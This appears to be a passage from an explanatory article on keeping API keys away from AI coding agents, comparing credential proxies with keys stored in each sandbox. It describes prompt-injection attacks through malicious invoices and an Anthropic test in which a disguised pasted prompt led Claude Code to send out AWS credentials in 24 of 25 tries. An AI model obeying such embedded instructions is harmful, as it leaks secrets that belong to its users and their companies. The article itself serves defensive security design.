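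Other credential stores have had breaches this year. OpenCode, which makes a coding agent, warned that a breach of its online console may have exposed the AI provider keys of 1.4% of users (The Hacker News, *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys*, 2026). *Klue Breach Enables Hackers to Compromise Cybersecurity Firms* (Poireault, 2026) reported in June that a breach involving OAuth tokens at Klue, a business intelligence platform, had affected at least five security companies.

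### Is one guarded store safer than a key in every sandbox?

Defenders of the design reply that the keys have to be somewhere, and that engineers can audit one small component far more easily than they can protect every sandbox. Their case is stronger because attackers can try many times. If only one malicious invoice in a thousand persuades an agent to give up a key, attackers who send 1,000 have about a 63% chance of getting at least one key, and one is enough if every sandbox holds the same key.

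An attack can also come through the user's own prompt. In a test at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prompt that looked like routine work but asked Claude Code to send away a file of AWS credentials. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Little marked the instruction as an attack, since it came from the user. If the credentials had been wrapped, the file would have contained only a placeholder. But if the pasted prompt had asked for refunds instead, whether they went through would still have depended on the proxy's rules.

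The reply is convincing for a small component, like Fly.io's isolated service for checking macaroons. But LiteLLM's gateway also manages budgets, model settings and an administrators' website, and each feature gives an attacker more code to search for flaws. Custom code is also a concern. Anthropic found that the widely used isolation software in its products held up well, while the proxy it had written itself was the part that failed in the Cowork case. A company that writes its own proxy should expect it to have similar weaknesses and have outsiders test it.

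Narrowed credentials and a payments key that works only from the proxy's address also limit what an intruder gains. The shop can keep the broker's strong credentials on a different machine from the proxy, which has to accept traffic from untrusted sandboxes. With Tokenizer, someone who copies the proxy's private key also needs the ciphertexts that its clients hold. An intruder who controls the running proxy can still read each key as it passes through, so the shop needs a list of every key the proxy can use and a practiced way to replace them all the same day.
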